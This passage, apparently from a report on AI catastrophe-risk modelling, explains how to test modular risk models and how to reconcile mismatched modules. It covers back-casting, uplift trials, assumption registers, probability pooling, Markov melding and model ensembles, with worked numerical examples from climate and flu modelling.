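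When the right output of an extreme run isn't obvious, the auditor can ask a module's author whether the result makes sense. Suppose the harm module uses a 5% risk from a survey, and the model gives 5% when the auditor sets the probability of HLMI to 100%. If the module's author says the risk would be higher if HLMI were certain to arrive, then the 5% already includes doubt about arrival, and the model has been counting that doubt twice.

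Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, which varies each input over its plausible range, as a partial substitute for checking a model against events. If large changes to an input barely move the result, errors in that input may matter less. They also suggest checking the stability of Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. In a newly assembled model, however, an input may have no effect because it is disconnected, so the auditor should find out why it doesn't matter.

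Extreme inputs rarely reveal an error by a constant factor. In the phishing example, the model counted campaigns instead of emails and was wrong by a factor of 1,000, but it would still correctly return zero attacks for zero campaigns. Some modules also work well within the range their authors intended but fail far outside it.

### Back-casting

Back-casting means running a model on past dates and comparing its output with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, for example. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that possible precursors are poorly documented. Back-casting is difficult even for cyberattacks, because estimates of damage vary widely between sources and databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

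Poor records can still expose a large mismatch. Suppose that the phishing model gives one successful attack in 2025 when the true number is 1,000. Even if the police record only a tenth of the attacks, they have 100 cases, and the model is plainly wrong. But if the auditor knows only that the records cover between 10% and 30% of attacks, the true number could be anywhere from about 330 to 1,000, and the auditor would probably miss a mismatch that makes the model wrong by a factor of 1.5.

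The test must use data from different years than the data used to set the parameters. A modeller could estimate the number of attackers and their success rates from data up to 2023, then compare the model's results with data from 2024 and 2025. This separation is harder with expert estimates, because experts asked today already know what happened in 2025.

The no-AI baseline is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks made without advanced AI will be increasingly difficult to identify, as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. Eventually, they say, researchers may have to recruit people for an experiment to estimate AI's effect.

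### Replacing a module with a trusted reference

If a better model of one part of the problem exists, the auditor can replace the module with it and keep everything else the same. Economists' models of climate policy, for example, combine a small climate module that turns emissions into warming with an economic module that weighs the damage from warming against the cost of cutting emissions. In *Are Economists Getting Climate Dynamics Right and Does It Matter?*, Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2021) tested several of the most important of these models by giving their climate modules a pulse of CO₂ and comparing the warming with that in climate scientists' own models.

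One study found that most of the economic models had far too long a delay between emissions and warming. Few of them allowed for the weakening of natural sinks, which absorb less CO₂ as they fill up and as the climate warms. Changing only the climate part of a model, while keeping the economic part the same, significantly changed the emissions it recommended. Both faults made the recommended carbon price too low, and the long delay also made it too sensitive to the discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future costs.

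The longer the delay between emissions and damage, the more the present value of the damage depends on the discount rate. Suppose that a tonne of CO₂ eventually causes $100 of damage. At a discount rate of 3%, that damage is worth $74 today if it comes after ten years and $23 if it comes after fifty. Raising the rate to 5% cuts the first figure by less than a fifth, to $61, and the second by more than half, to $9. A model with the wrong delay could still give a plausible temperature for 2100, so the fault is easy to miss.

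AI risk has no equivalent of the climate scientists' models, but an assembler can still swap one module for another of similar quality. This shows how much the choice matters, but not which module is right. For example, an assembler might have two timeline modules, one with early arrival and one with late, and two harm modules to swap between.

| | Early timeline | Late timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm module A | 9% | 3% |
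| Harm module B | 4% | 4% |

Harm module B gives the same result for both timelines. Either its developers believe that the date makes no difference, or the module ignores the date. The auditor might have missed this if they had swapped only the harm modules.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that AI risk needs several models rather than one. Agreement between models with different assumptions increases confidence in the result, and disagreement can show which assumptions matter most. Weather forecasters can also weight each model by how well it has predicted the weather, but AI risk models have no comparable record.

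### Partial validation through uplift trials

A controlled trial can test one part of a risk model even when nobody can test the whole. Jackson and colleagues propose using uplift studies, in which researchers give novices an AI system and a task, such as a hacking challenge, and measure how much the AI helps. They recommend comparing the result with the risk model's own estimate before using it to update the model. If the modeller updates the parameter first, the model will match the trial whether or not the original estimate was accurate.

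A small trial may settle little. In the laboratory trial described by Parry and colleagues, about four of 77 novices completed the core tasks with AI, and about five of 76 did so without it. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to nearly 3. If a risk model had predicted that AI would double novices' success rate, the trial could not have ruled that out. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling would need roughly 640 novices.

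The trial's result also needs an interface record. The risk model may require the probability that an organised group with newer AI completes a longer project, and using the trial's figure unchanged would then create a new mismatch. Touzet and colleagues list validated links between laboratory evaluations and real-world risk among the priorities for future research.

### Asking experts what future they pictured

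The last test asks the experts behind each module to describe the future they imagined when they read the neighbouring module's premise. Suppose that the timeline module passes on the statement "HLMI arrives in 2035". The auditor sends the safety researchers that sentence, with nothing else, and asks each of them to write half a page in answer to questions such as these:

- Who has the AI, and how many organisations could run it?
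- What could the best AI do a year earlier?
- How well do banks, hospitals and governments protect themselves?
- What have governments done about AI since 2026?
- How fast is the economy growing?

The forecasters then read the descriptions and mark anything that conflicts with what they meant. The forecasters also describe the world they picture when they read that an attacker has unrestricted access to expert-level AI, and the safety researchers correct that description.

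Suppose a safety researcher pictured one company secretly running HLMI, while the forecasters pictured several companies releasing it within months of each other. The auditor can explain the difference and ask the researcher for a new estimate. If the estimate falls from 10% to 4%, the mismatch had made the original figure 2.5 times as high as it should be for the scenario the forecasters pictured. The test therefore both finds the error and measures its size. The written explanations in Karger and colleagues' survey served a similar purpose.

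The test has weaknesses. People asked months later may invent a future that fits the number they gave, so the auditor should ask soon after the original estimate. Experts with similar backgrounds may also picture the same unlikely future without noticing, as the falling-body contest suggests. One or two readers from another field can help with that.

A language model could do a first pass with less work by reading the documentation of both modules and listing assumptions that conflict. The auditor can easily measure its accuracy by planting known mismatches in a copy of the documents, as Murray and colleagues did when they gave a reviewer false probabilities, and counting how many the language model finds. If it finds 16 of 20 planted mismatches and reports 10 conflicts that do not exist, it catches 80% of the mismatches and 62% of its warnings are right.

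There are reasons to test language models on this task before relying on them. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent probability estimates and leaned towards well-documented subjects. Listing written assumptions is probably easier than estimating probabilities, but a language model can't extract assumptions that the author never wrote down, which are the ones the experts' descriptions are meant to reveal.

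### Tracking assumptions after the tests

A model that passes every test can become inconsistent later, when events overturn an assumption in one module. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed a system that lists the assumptions behind every parameter, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are. The list includes assumptions inside a module, such as how much skill an attacker needs for one step, whereas an interface record covers only what passes between modules. The entries below are invented examples for a cyberattack module, and the last column adds the event that should lead to a review.

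| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Event that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 criminal groups attempt this attack each year | Police and security company reports for 2025 | Medium | Reports describe a new kind of attacker |
| Writing the malware requires a skilled programmer | Interviews with six specialists | Low | An AI system completes this step in an evaluation |
| Most hospitals install security updates within a month | Survey of 300 hospitals | High | A large attack succeeds through an old flaw |
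| The AI company's filter stops half of the attempts | The company's own tests | Low | Researchers publish a way around the filter |

The register helps the modeller decide which assumptions to recheck when new evidence arrives. If an evaluation shows that AI can write the malware unaided, the second assumption fails, and the first probably needs rechecking too, because groups without programmers may now attempt the attack. Low-confidence entries with a large effect on the result deserve attention first. In this example, those would be the second and fourth, if the sensitivity analysis confirms that the result depends on them.

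Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that substantive new evidence should trigger updates, rather than fixed dates alone. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation, and the failure of a core assumption. Updating on fixed dates also wastes work in years when little has changed, although an annual review is still useful in case someone misses a trigger.

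Watching for triggers requires information that modellers may not have. Jackson and colleagues mention threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI systems, but AI companies hold many of those logs. Participants wanted an independent body to help share this information, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also said that an organisation should not audit a model after working for its developers.

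### Testing without observations or a reference model

The researchers in the two climate cases had evidence that AI risk modellers lack. Countries had measured their forests for years, so two estimates of land carbon existed for the same period. Climate scientists had detailed models that economists could use as a reference. No one has observed the arrival of transformative AI or a catastrophe after it, and no model of either is as trusted as those climate models.

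An auditor can run four of the six tests on any AI risk model, because they need neither observations nor a reference: checking units and dates, comparing two modules' figures, trying extreme inputs and collecting experts' descriptions. Back-casting works for frequent events such as phishing, and for inputs with a recent history such as investment, computing power and benchmark scores, but it cannot test the probability of a catastrophe given HLMI. Replacing a module shows how much the result depends on it, but without a reference it cannot show whether the module is right.

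In the land-carbon case, field measurements revealed that the two sides disagreed but could not settle which definition was right, because measuring a tree does not show how much of its growth came from planting and how much from extra CO₂. The researchers explained most of the gap by comparing the definitions and calculating the quantity that only one side included. AI risk modellers can already compare definitions, but they often have to ask experts to estimate the missing quantity, such as the chance that AI transforms the economy once HLMI exists.

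## Repairing a mismatch: shared definitions, translation, pooling or separate results

Once an auditor has found a mismatch and worked out how much it matters, the assembler can repair it in one of five ways.

| Repair | What it costs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Impose one definition or scenario on every module | Authors must rerun their modules or question their experts again | The authors are available and willing |
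| Translate between definitions | Someone must estimate the quantity that neither author supplied | The modules are finished and both definitions are clear |
| Pool the conflicting probabilities | The weights are a matter of judgement, and one number replaces two | Both probabilities describe the same event in the same world |
| Merge the modules into one | Months of work by people who understand both subjects | Each module's output changes the other's |
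| Keep several models and report them side by side | Readers have to deal with several results | The experts hold different theories or values, or nobody can recover what a number meant |

Shared definitions and translation remove differences in meaning, while pooling only combines numbers. An assembler who pools estimates before checking that the experts mean the same thing can therefore produce an estimate that none of them would accept.

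### Shared scenarios

Climate researchers share background assumptions on a large scale, through five scenarios called the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). Each describes a possible course for the rest of the century, with figures for population, education, cities and income. In one, countries cooperate and consume less, and world population ends the century at about 7 billion. In another, rival regions invest little in education, and population passes 12 billion. The pathways include no new climate policy. Researchers add this separately by choosing how much extra heat the atmosphere traps in 2100. A study labelled "SSP2-4.5", for example, combines the middle pathway with 4.5 watts of extra heat per square metre.

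This arrangement lets a hydrologist who studies floods and an economist who studies crop prices use the same population and the same warming without ever meeting. It also exposes combinations of assumptions that cannot happen. Modelling teams found no way to limit warming to about 1.5 °C in the pathway of rival regions, so the standard set omits that combination. An AI risk model could use the same test to reject a world with both a long international pause and the fastest timeline. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress are a first step, but they leave out regulation.

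The pathways have two limits that matter for risk estimates. They have no probabilities, by design, so a modeller can calculate the damage in each pathway but not the expected damage overall. And average world income per person keeps rising in all five, so a study that uses only these pathways leaves out a century of stagnation.

### A shared specification for the social cost of carbon

A common scenario fixes what modules assume, and a common specification also fixes what they pass to each other. The best example concerns the social cost of carbon, the total damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of CO₂. The US government used to calculate it by averaging the results of three existing models, each with its own treatment of climate and damage. It gave all three the same growth scenarios and fixed discount rates. The rates did not vary with economic growth in the scenario,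 although economists usually link the two.

In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed replacing this with four modules. The first would project population, income and emissions. The second would turn emissions into warming, the third would turn warming into damage, and the fourth would discount the damage. Specialists could then improve one module without rebuilding the others. The committee also wanted uncertainty to carry through from one module to the next, and the discount rate to depend on economic growth.

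Rennert and colleagues built such a model and published it in 2022 as *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO₂*. It draws thousands of possible futures, and the same growth path feeds the emissions, the damage and the discount rate in each one. The discount rate follows a standard formula:

discount rate = 0.2% + 1.24 × growth in consumption per person.

The link matters because faster growth raises both the future damage and the discount rate, which have opposite effects on what the damage is worth today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consumption per person grows by 1% a year in one future and 2% in another, and that the damage a century from now is proportional to income, at $100 and $268. The discount rates are 1.44% and 2.68%, so the damage is worth $24 today in the slow future and $19 in the fast one. A modeller who combined the damage from the fast future with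 the discount rate from the slow one would get $64, about three times either correct value.

The result was $185 per tonne, with a 90% range from $44 to $413, compared with the government's figure of $51. With a near-term discount rate of 3%, close to the rate used for the government's figure, the result was $80. Most of the increase therefore came from discounting, which was easy to find out because the model was modular.

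The work took about five years after the committee's report and relied on established models of climate and population. AI risk modelers have fewer existing parts to reuse. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants discussed standard components, such as shared lists of attackers' steps. Cybersecurity already has one in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Someone assembling an AI risk model could still copy the easiest part of the 2017 plan, which was to decide what each module must receive and return before anyone builds it. The specification for a timeline module might require it to return the arrival year, investment and regulation in every simulated future, so that later modules can sample all three together.

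### Translation

Translation suits finished modules that their authors cannot rerun. Climate researchers used it for land carbon. Whoever combines the modules needs a conversion rule, which is usually uncertain.

*Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2016) carries this kind of uncertainty forward when joining two models of the 2010–11 flu season in England. One model estimated confirmed admissions to intensive care from weekly hospital counts. The other estimated the severity of the whole wave of infections and needed total admissions. The hospital data covered only part of the wave, so the two numbers had different meanings. The researchers linked them with a detection probability, the share of all admissions that the hospital model would capture, and gave it a distribution with an average of 60% and a 95% range from roughly 30% to 86%. If the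 hospital model had found 300 confirmed admissions, the average would imply about 500 in total, and the 95% range would imply roughly 350 to 1,000.

Someone combining AI risk modules can likewise use a distribution instead of a single figure for the chance that AI can do all work, given that it can do most office work.

### Pooling two probabilities

Suppose that a timeline module gives a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035, and that the authors of a harm module assumed 20%. Both numbers are invented. If they refer to the same event, the assembler can pool them. Linear pooling takes a weighted average, which is 40% with equal weights. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight, does the same for the chances of no arrival, and rescales the two products so that they sum to one. With equal weights this gives

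√(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ [√(0.6 × 0.2) + √(0.4 × 0.8)] ≈ 38%.

A third rule, product of experts, uses a weight of one for each module. The table compares the rules on three pairs of probabilities.

| Rule | 60% and 20% | 60% and 1% | 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 40% | 30.5% | 60% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 38% | 11% | 60% |
| Product of experts | 27% | 1.5% | 69% |

The choice of pooling rule makes little difference for the first pair but a large difference for the second. Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to a module that is nearly certain, and a module that gives 0% forces the pooled result to 0%. In the last column, product of experts combines two modules that agree on 60% into 69%, as if each had separate evidence. Timeline modules often rely on the same evidence, such as METR's time horizons, so product of experts would count that evidence twice. Goudie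 and colleagues call it the least intuitive of the three rules and recommend it only if the result represents what people believed beforehand.

Linear pooling suits a case where one of the two modules is probably right but nobody knows which. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling, so an assembler who expects frequent updates may prefer it. Suppose that a test result is twice as likely if AI will arrive by 2035 as it is otherwise. Logarithmic pooling then gives 55% in either order, while linear pooling gives 54% if the modules are updated first and 57% if they are pooled first.

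### Bayesian melding and Markov melding

Modules usually contain whole distributions linked to other quantities, so changing one number may make the rest inconsistent. Bayesian melding is a method for models whose users have opinions about both the inputs and the output. Poole and Raftery published it in 2000 as a refinement of an earlier method for estimating the bowhead whale population. The earlier method's results could depend on how the modeller chose to write the parameters.

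Chiu and Westveld (2013), in *Physical Statistics or Statistical Physics?*, explain the procedure with a toy experiment in which a student drops marbles to measure gravity. In an AI version, the inputs might be the growth of spending and the computing power that powerful AI requires. Running the experts' opinions about these through the model produces one distribution for the arrival year. The experts may also have a direct opinion about the arrival year, which gives a second. Melding combines them:

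melded distribution ∝ (distribution from the model)^α × (direct opinion)^(1−α).

The symbol ∝ means that the result is rescaled to sum to one. The modeller chooses α, which sets how much weight the model gets, from 0 (only the direct opinion is used) to 1 (only the model is used).

Melding then adjusts the inputs to match the pooled output. Suppose the model gives 60% for arrival by 2035, the direct opinion gives 20%, and α is one half. The melded probability is 38%. To match it, melding multiplies the weight of every combination of spending and computing requirements that led to arrival by 2035 by 0.63, and the weight of every other combination by 1.55. This keeps the inputs consistent with the output, which they would not be if the assembler changed only the output to 38%.

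Markov melding, the method in the flu study, extends the idea to several models that share a quantity. For two modules, the formula is

p(φ, ψ₁, ψ₂, Y₁, Y₂) = p_pool(φ) × [p₁(φ, ψ₁, Y₁) ÷ p₁(φ)] × [p₂(φ, ψ₂, Y₂) ÷ p₂(φ)].

Here φ is the shared quantity, such as whether AI arrives by 2035. The ψ terms are the quantities that appear in only one module, and the Y terms are each module's data. Dividing by p₁(φ) and p₂(φ) removes each module's distribution for φ, and multiplying by p_pool(φ) replaces it with the pooled distribution. What each module implies about its other quantities, given a value of φ, stays the same.

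Suppose the harm module gives a 4% chance that AI arrives by 2035 and then causes a catastrophe. Dividing by the module's own 20% chance of arrival gives a 20% risk of catastrophe given arrival. Multiplying that by the pooled 38% chance of arrival gives 7.6%. Multiplying the 4% by 38% directly would count the chance of arrival twice and give 1.5%.

Markov melding assumes that the modules are conditionally independent given φ. A timeline module and a harm module that both depend on the same forecast of government regulation would break this assumption, unless φ included the regulation as well as the arrival.

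AI risk models often link their modules in a chain, with one quantity connecting timelines to capabilities and another connecting capabilities to harm. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (Liu and Goudie, 2026) presents a new way to compute the melded result for such chains, including an example with 11 submodels. Earlier methods became unreliable as chains grew longer. Many researchers avoid the computation by passing a single best estimate from one model to the next as if it were certain. Liu and Goudie point out that this makes the final uncertainty range too narrow.

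Melding also needs data to work well. In the flu study, the estimates for adults were almost the same whichever pooling rule the researchers used, because the hospital data outweighed the starting opinions. There are no such data for AI catastrophe, so the result depends on the pooling rule and its weights. Goudie and colleagues say the choice of weights is subjective. They also advise against melding when the models conflict strongly, and recommend finding the cause of the conflict first.

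### What pooling cannot detect

The cause may be a difference in meaning. Suppose the assembler in the example reads the interface records and learns that the 60% referred to AI able to do most office work, while the 20% referred to AI able to do all work. Both figures could be right, because AI able to do all work can also do most office work. The pooled 38% is not the probability of either event. The calculation could not have revealed this, because the formulas contain only the numbers, and a figure between 20% and 60% looks like a sensible compromise.

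The assembler asks each group for the probability it had not given. The forecasters give a 30% chance that AI can do all work, and the harm modelers give a 40% chance that it can do most office work. As in the earlier chain-rule example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI can do all work and 2% if it can do only office work.

| | Most office work by 2035 | All work by 2035 | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
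| Forecasters | 60% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Harm module's authors | 40% | 20% | 4.4% |

The melded estimate was 7.6%, higher than either group's consistent result. Averaging two opinions should never give a risk higher than both, and it did here only because the melded estimate combined the forecasters' probability for the easier event with the danger of the harder one.

A real disagreement remains once the definitions match, with estimates of 30% and 20% for AI able to do all work. The assembler can now pool these estimates, and linear and logarithmic pooling both give about 25%. The choice between them makes less difference than usual because part of the original gap came from the differing definitions.

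### Merging the modules

Merging modules removes the interface between them. The AI Futures Project did this when it combined its timeline and takeoff forecasts. Like integral modelling, merging requires people who understand every subject involved.

Goudie and colleagues give a condition for splitting a model that also helps with deciding whether to merge. Modellers can safely separate two parts only if the quantity passed between them accounts for every connection between them. Their example is a model of the lapwing, a British wading bird, that combines counts of breeding birds with records of which ringed birds were later found dead. The survival rate links the two parts. The researchers split the model at this link, fitted the ring data first, and then brought in the counts. The results matched those of the complete model and took about 13 hours to compute instead of 22. With the counts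 included, frosty winters appeared to reduce adult survival less than the ring data alone implied.

In an AI risk model, a later module could affect an earlier one. For example, an economic module's growth forecast changes the investment that a timeline module depends on, so passing on only an arrival date leaves out that connection. The assembler can merge the two modules, or keep them separate and pass investment and growth between them too. Passing the extra variables usually takes much less time and leaves both modules replaceable. Merging makes sense when each side affects the other every year, as investment and automation do in GATE.

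If information can flow backwards, errors in a poor harm module will change the timeline as well. Statisticians sometimes prevent this with a "cut", which lets the first module influence the second but not the reverse. A cut protects a timeline based on good evidence from a speculative harm module, but it also ignores any evidence about the timeline that the harm module's data might contain.

### What expert panels must agree on

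In some problems, the modules belong to different groups of experts who will keep revising them. The statisticians Jim Smith, Martine Barons and Manuele Leonelli argue in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) that large decisions often need a system that links the groups' separate judgements, instead of one overarching probability model. Their examples include nuclear emergencies, where different specialists model different parts of the problem and advise a team of officials who must choose an action.

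*Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) warns that simply connecting the panels' outputs can lead officials to a worse decision. Suppose, in an invented accident, that the weather panel thinks the wind is equally likely to miss a town or to bring it a dose of 100 units. The health panel expects 1,000 illnesses if the dose exceeds 60 units and none otherwise. If the weather panel passes on only its average of 50 units, the health panel predicts no illnesses, when the correct expectation is 500, and the officials do not evacuate. Both panels were right about their own subjects, but the average left out information the health panel needed.

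*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) applies the approach to food policy and lists what the panels have to settle before anyone combines their judgements:

- **Who answers for what.** Each part of the problem has a panel with the best expertise, and the other panels adopt its models, reasoning and estimates. The health panel would use the weather panel's forecast even if some of its members had doubts about it.
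- **What is irrelevant to what.** The panels agree on statements such as "once we know the dose, the wind direction tells us nothing more about illness". These statements determine which variables must cross each interface.
- **How to value outcomes.** Everyone accepts the same general form for the decision maker's preferences, including whether the value of one outcome depends on the level of another. For example, the officials might value each life saved equally whatever the economic cost, or might not.

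An AI risk team could write down all three in a meeting or two. The second would catch many missing dependences, because someone would have to say aloud, for example, that the number of companies with powerful AI has no effect on the risk once the arrival date is given. Another panel could then object.

Deference is harder when the subject is the arrival of transformative AI. A health panel has good reason to accept weather forecasters' estimates because the forecasters have a record of accurate predictions. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting transformative AI, and the economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters who might claim to be the experts give quite different answers. Agreeing to use one panel's arrival dates would make the model coherent, meaning that its probabilities and preferences fit together, but it could also exclude the people who turn out to be right.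 In AI risk, deference works best for narrower subjects, such as how hospitals protect their networks.

### Several models side by side

Jackson and colleagues give two reasons why their workshop preferred several AI risk models to one. The first is that different models suit different questions. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system exceeds a risk limit needs a model that is clear about cases near the limit. A company choosing between safeguards needs a model that accurately represents how each safeguard works. A single model built for both purposes may distort the answers.

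The other reason is uncertainty about the structure of the problem. Climate scientists and epidemiologists run ensembles, which are groups of models with different assumptions, and compare or average the results. One way to average is to weight each model by how well it has predicted past events. Suppose a modeller trusts two models equally, and then an event happens that had a 60% probability in the first model and 20% in the second. Their weights become 75% and 25%. If a future risk is 4% in the first model and 12% in the second, the weighted average is 6%, compared with 8% under equal weights. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasts in which this method produced narrower and better calibrated ranges than the raw ensemble.

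The weights for pooling models of AI catastrophe would come from judgement, because there is no record of past catastrophes to test the models against. Climate models share code and ideas, so scientists do not count agreement between twenty of them as twenty separate confirmations. The same caution applies to AI timeline models that extrapolate the same benchmark data.

A climate ensemble also depends on standardisation. The modelling groups run the same scenarios and report the same variables in the same units, such as the average temperature near the surface, but they represent clouds, oceans and forests differently. Because they all mean the same thing by temperature, the spread in their results shows how much those representations matter. If half of the groups reported ocean temperature and the others air temperature over land, part of the spread would come from measuring different things.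 An ensemble of AI risk models therefore needs common interface records as much as a single model does.

### Whether harmonisation hides disagreement

Critics of harmonisation worry that it makes experts appear to agree. If an assembler tells every author to assume growth of 2.5% a year, an economist who expects AI to raise growth to 10% cannot express the opinion that matters most. The combined model then produces one estimate with a modest range, and a policymaker may conclude that the experts agree. If the common scenario is wrong, every module will also be wrong in the same direction.

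The objection holds for imposed beliefs, such as the 2.5%, but it is much weaker against imposed definitions, because two groups can be asked for the probability of the same event without being told what that probability is. In the office-work example, using a common definition showed that the forecasters and the harm module's authors disagreed by 10 percentage points about the probability of AI able to do all work. The original 60% and 20% had suggested a disagreement of 40 points, and the pooled 38% had shown none.

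An assembler who imposes scenarios can also represent disagreement by running more than one. The economist who expects rapid growth can supply a scenario in which it happens, and the model gives a result for each scenario. The US Environmental Protection Agency did something similar for the social cost of carbon in 2023. It kept the four-module structure but ran three damage modules, and it published the separate results as well as their average of about $190. Anyone who trusted only one damage module could use its figure.

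Variants can also show which disagreements matter. In the table above, someone who cares only about AI able to do all work would leave out the 2% risk from lesser AI, which changes the results to 6% and 4%. The choice of event changes each estimate by about a tenth and the choice of forecaster by about half, so further work should go into the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues say that structured disagreement is more useful to decision makers than consensus, and that decision makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. Evidence may settle a disagreement about facts, such as how many hospitals update their software, and pooling is reasonable until it does. Disagreements about theory, such as whether AI progress will speed itself up, are better kept as separate models, because the average of a fast takeoff and a slow one may be a medium takeoff that neither side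 considers likely. Values should not be pooled without the decision maker's consent. The discount rate, for example, is partly a judgement about how much weight to give people in the future, and Rennert and colleagues reported their results for several rates.

The drawback of running variants is that their number grows quickly. Two definitions, three timelines, three harm modules and two assumptions about regulation make 36 combinations, and few readers will study all of them. A report can show the highest and lowest consistent results, a central one, and the choice that contributes most to the difference between them. It should also include the full set in an appendix, because selecting three results from 36 can hide a disagreement almost as well as averaging them.

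### A decision rule when time is short

An assembler with a day or two cannot build a shared scenario or learn to use Markov melding. The following order puts the quickest and most useful steps first:

1. **Run the model under both readings of the mismatched variable.** If the decision would be the same, record the mismatch and go on to the next one.
2. **Check the meaning before the numbers.** Compare the event, dates and world state in the two interface records. If they differ, write to the authors of the module that is easier to change and ask for one new estimate under the other module's definition.
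3. **Translate if nobody answers.** Use a range for the missing quantity, and report the results at both ends of it.
4. **Pool only what remains.** Once both probabilities describe the same event in the same world, take the simple average and print the original figures beside it. If one is more than about ten times the other, look for the reason before averaging.
5. **Widen the interface if the modules affect each other.** Pass the shared cause, such as regulation or investment, along with the original variable. Leave a full merger for a later version.
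6. **Report separate results when the meaning is lost or the experts hold different theories or values.** Label each with its definition and conditions, and do not average them.

The threshold of ten in step 4 is an untested rule of thumb. It is needed because linear and logarithmic pooling give similar answers for estimates of 60% and 20% but very different ones for 60% and 1%, so beyond some point the choice of rule would determine the result. If there is time for only one step, it should be the first, because two labelled results are more useful to a reader than one result with an unrepaired mismatch.
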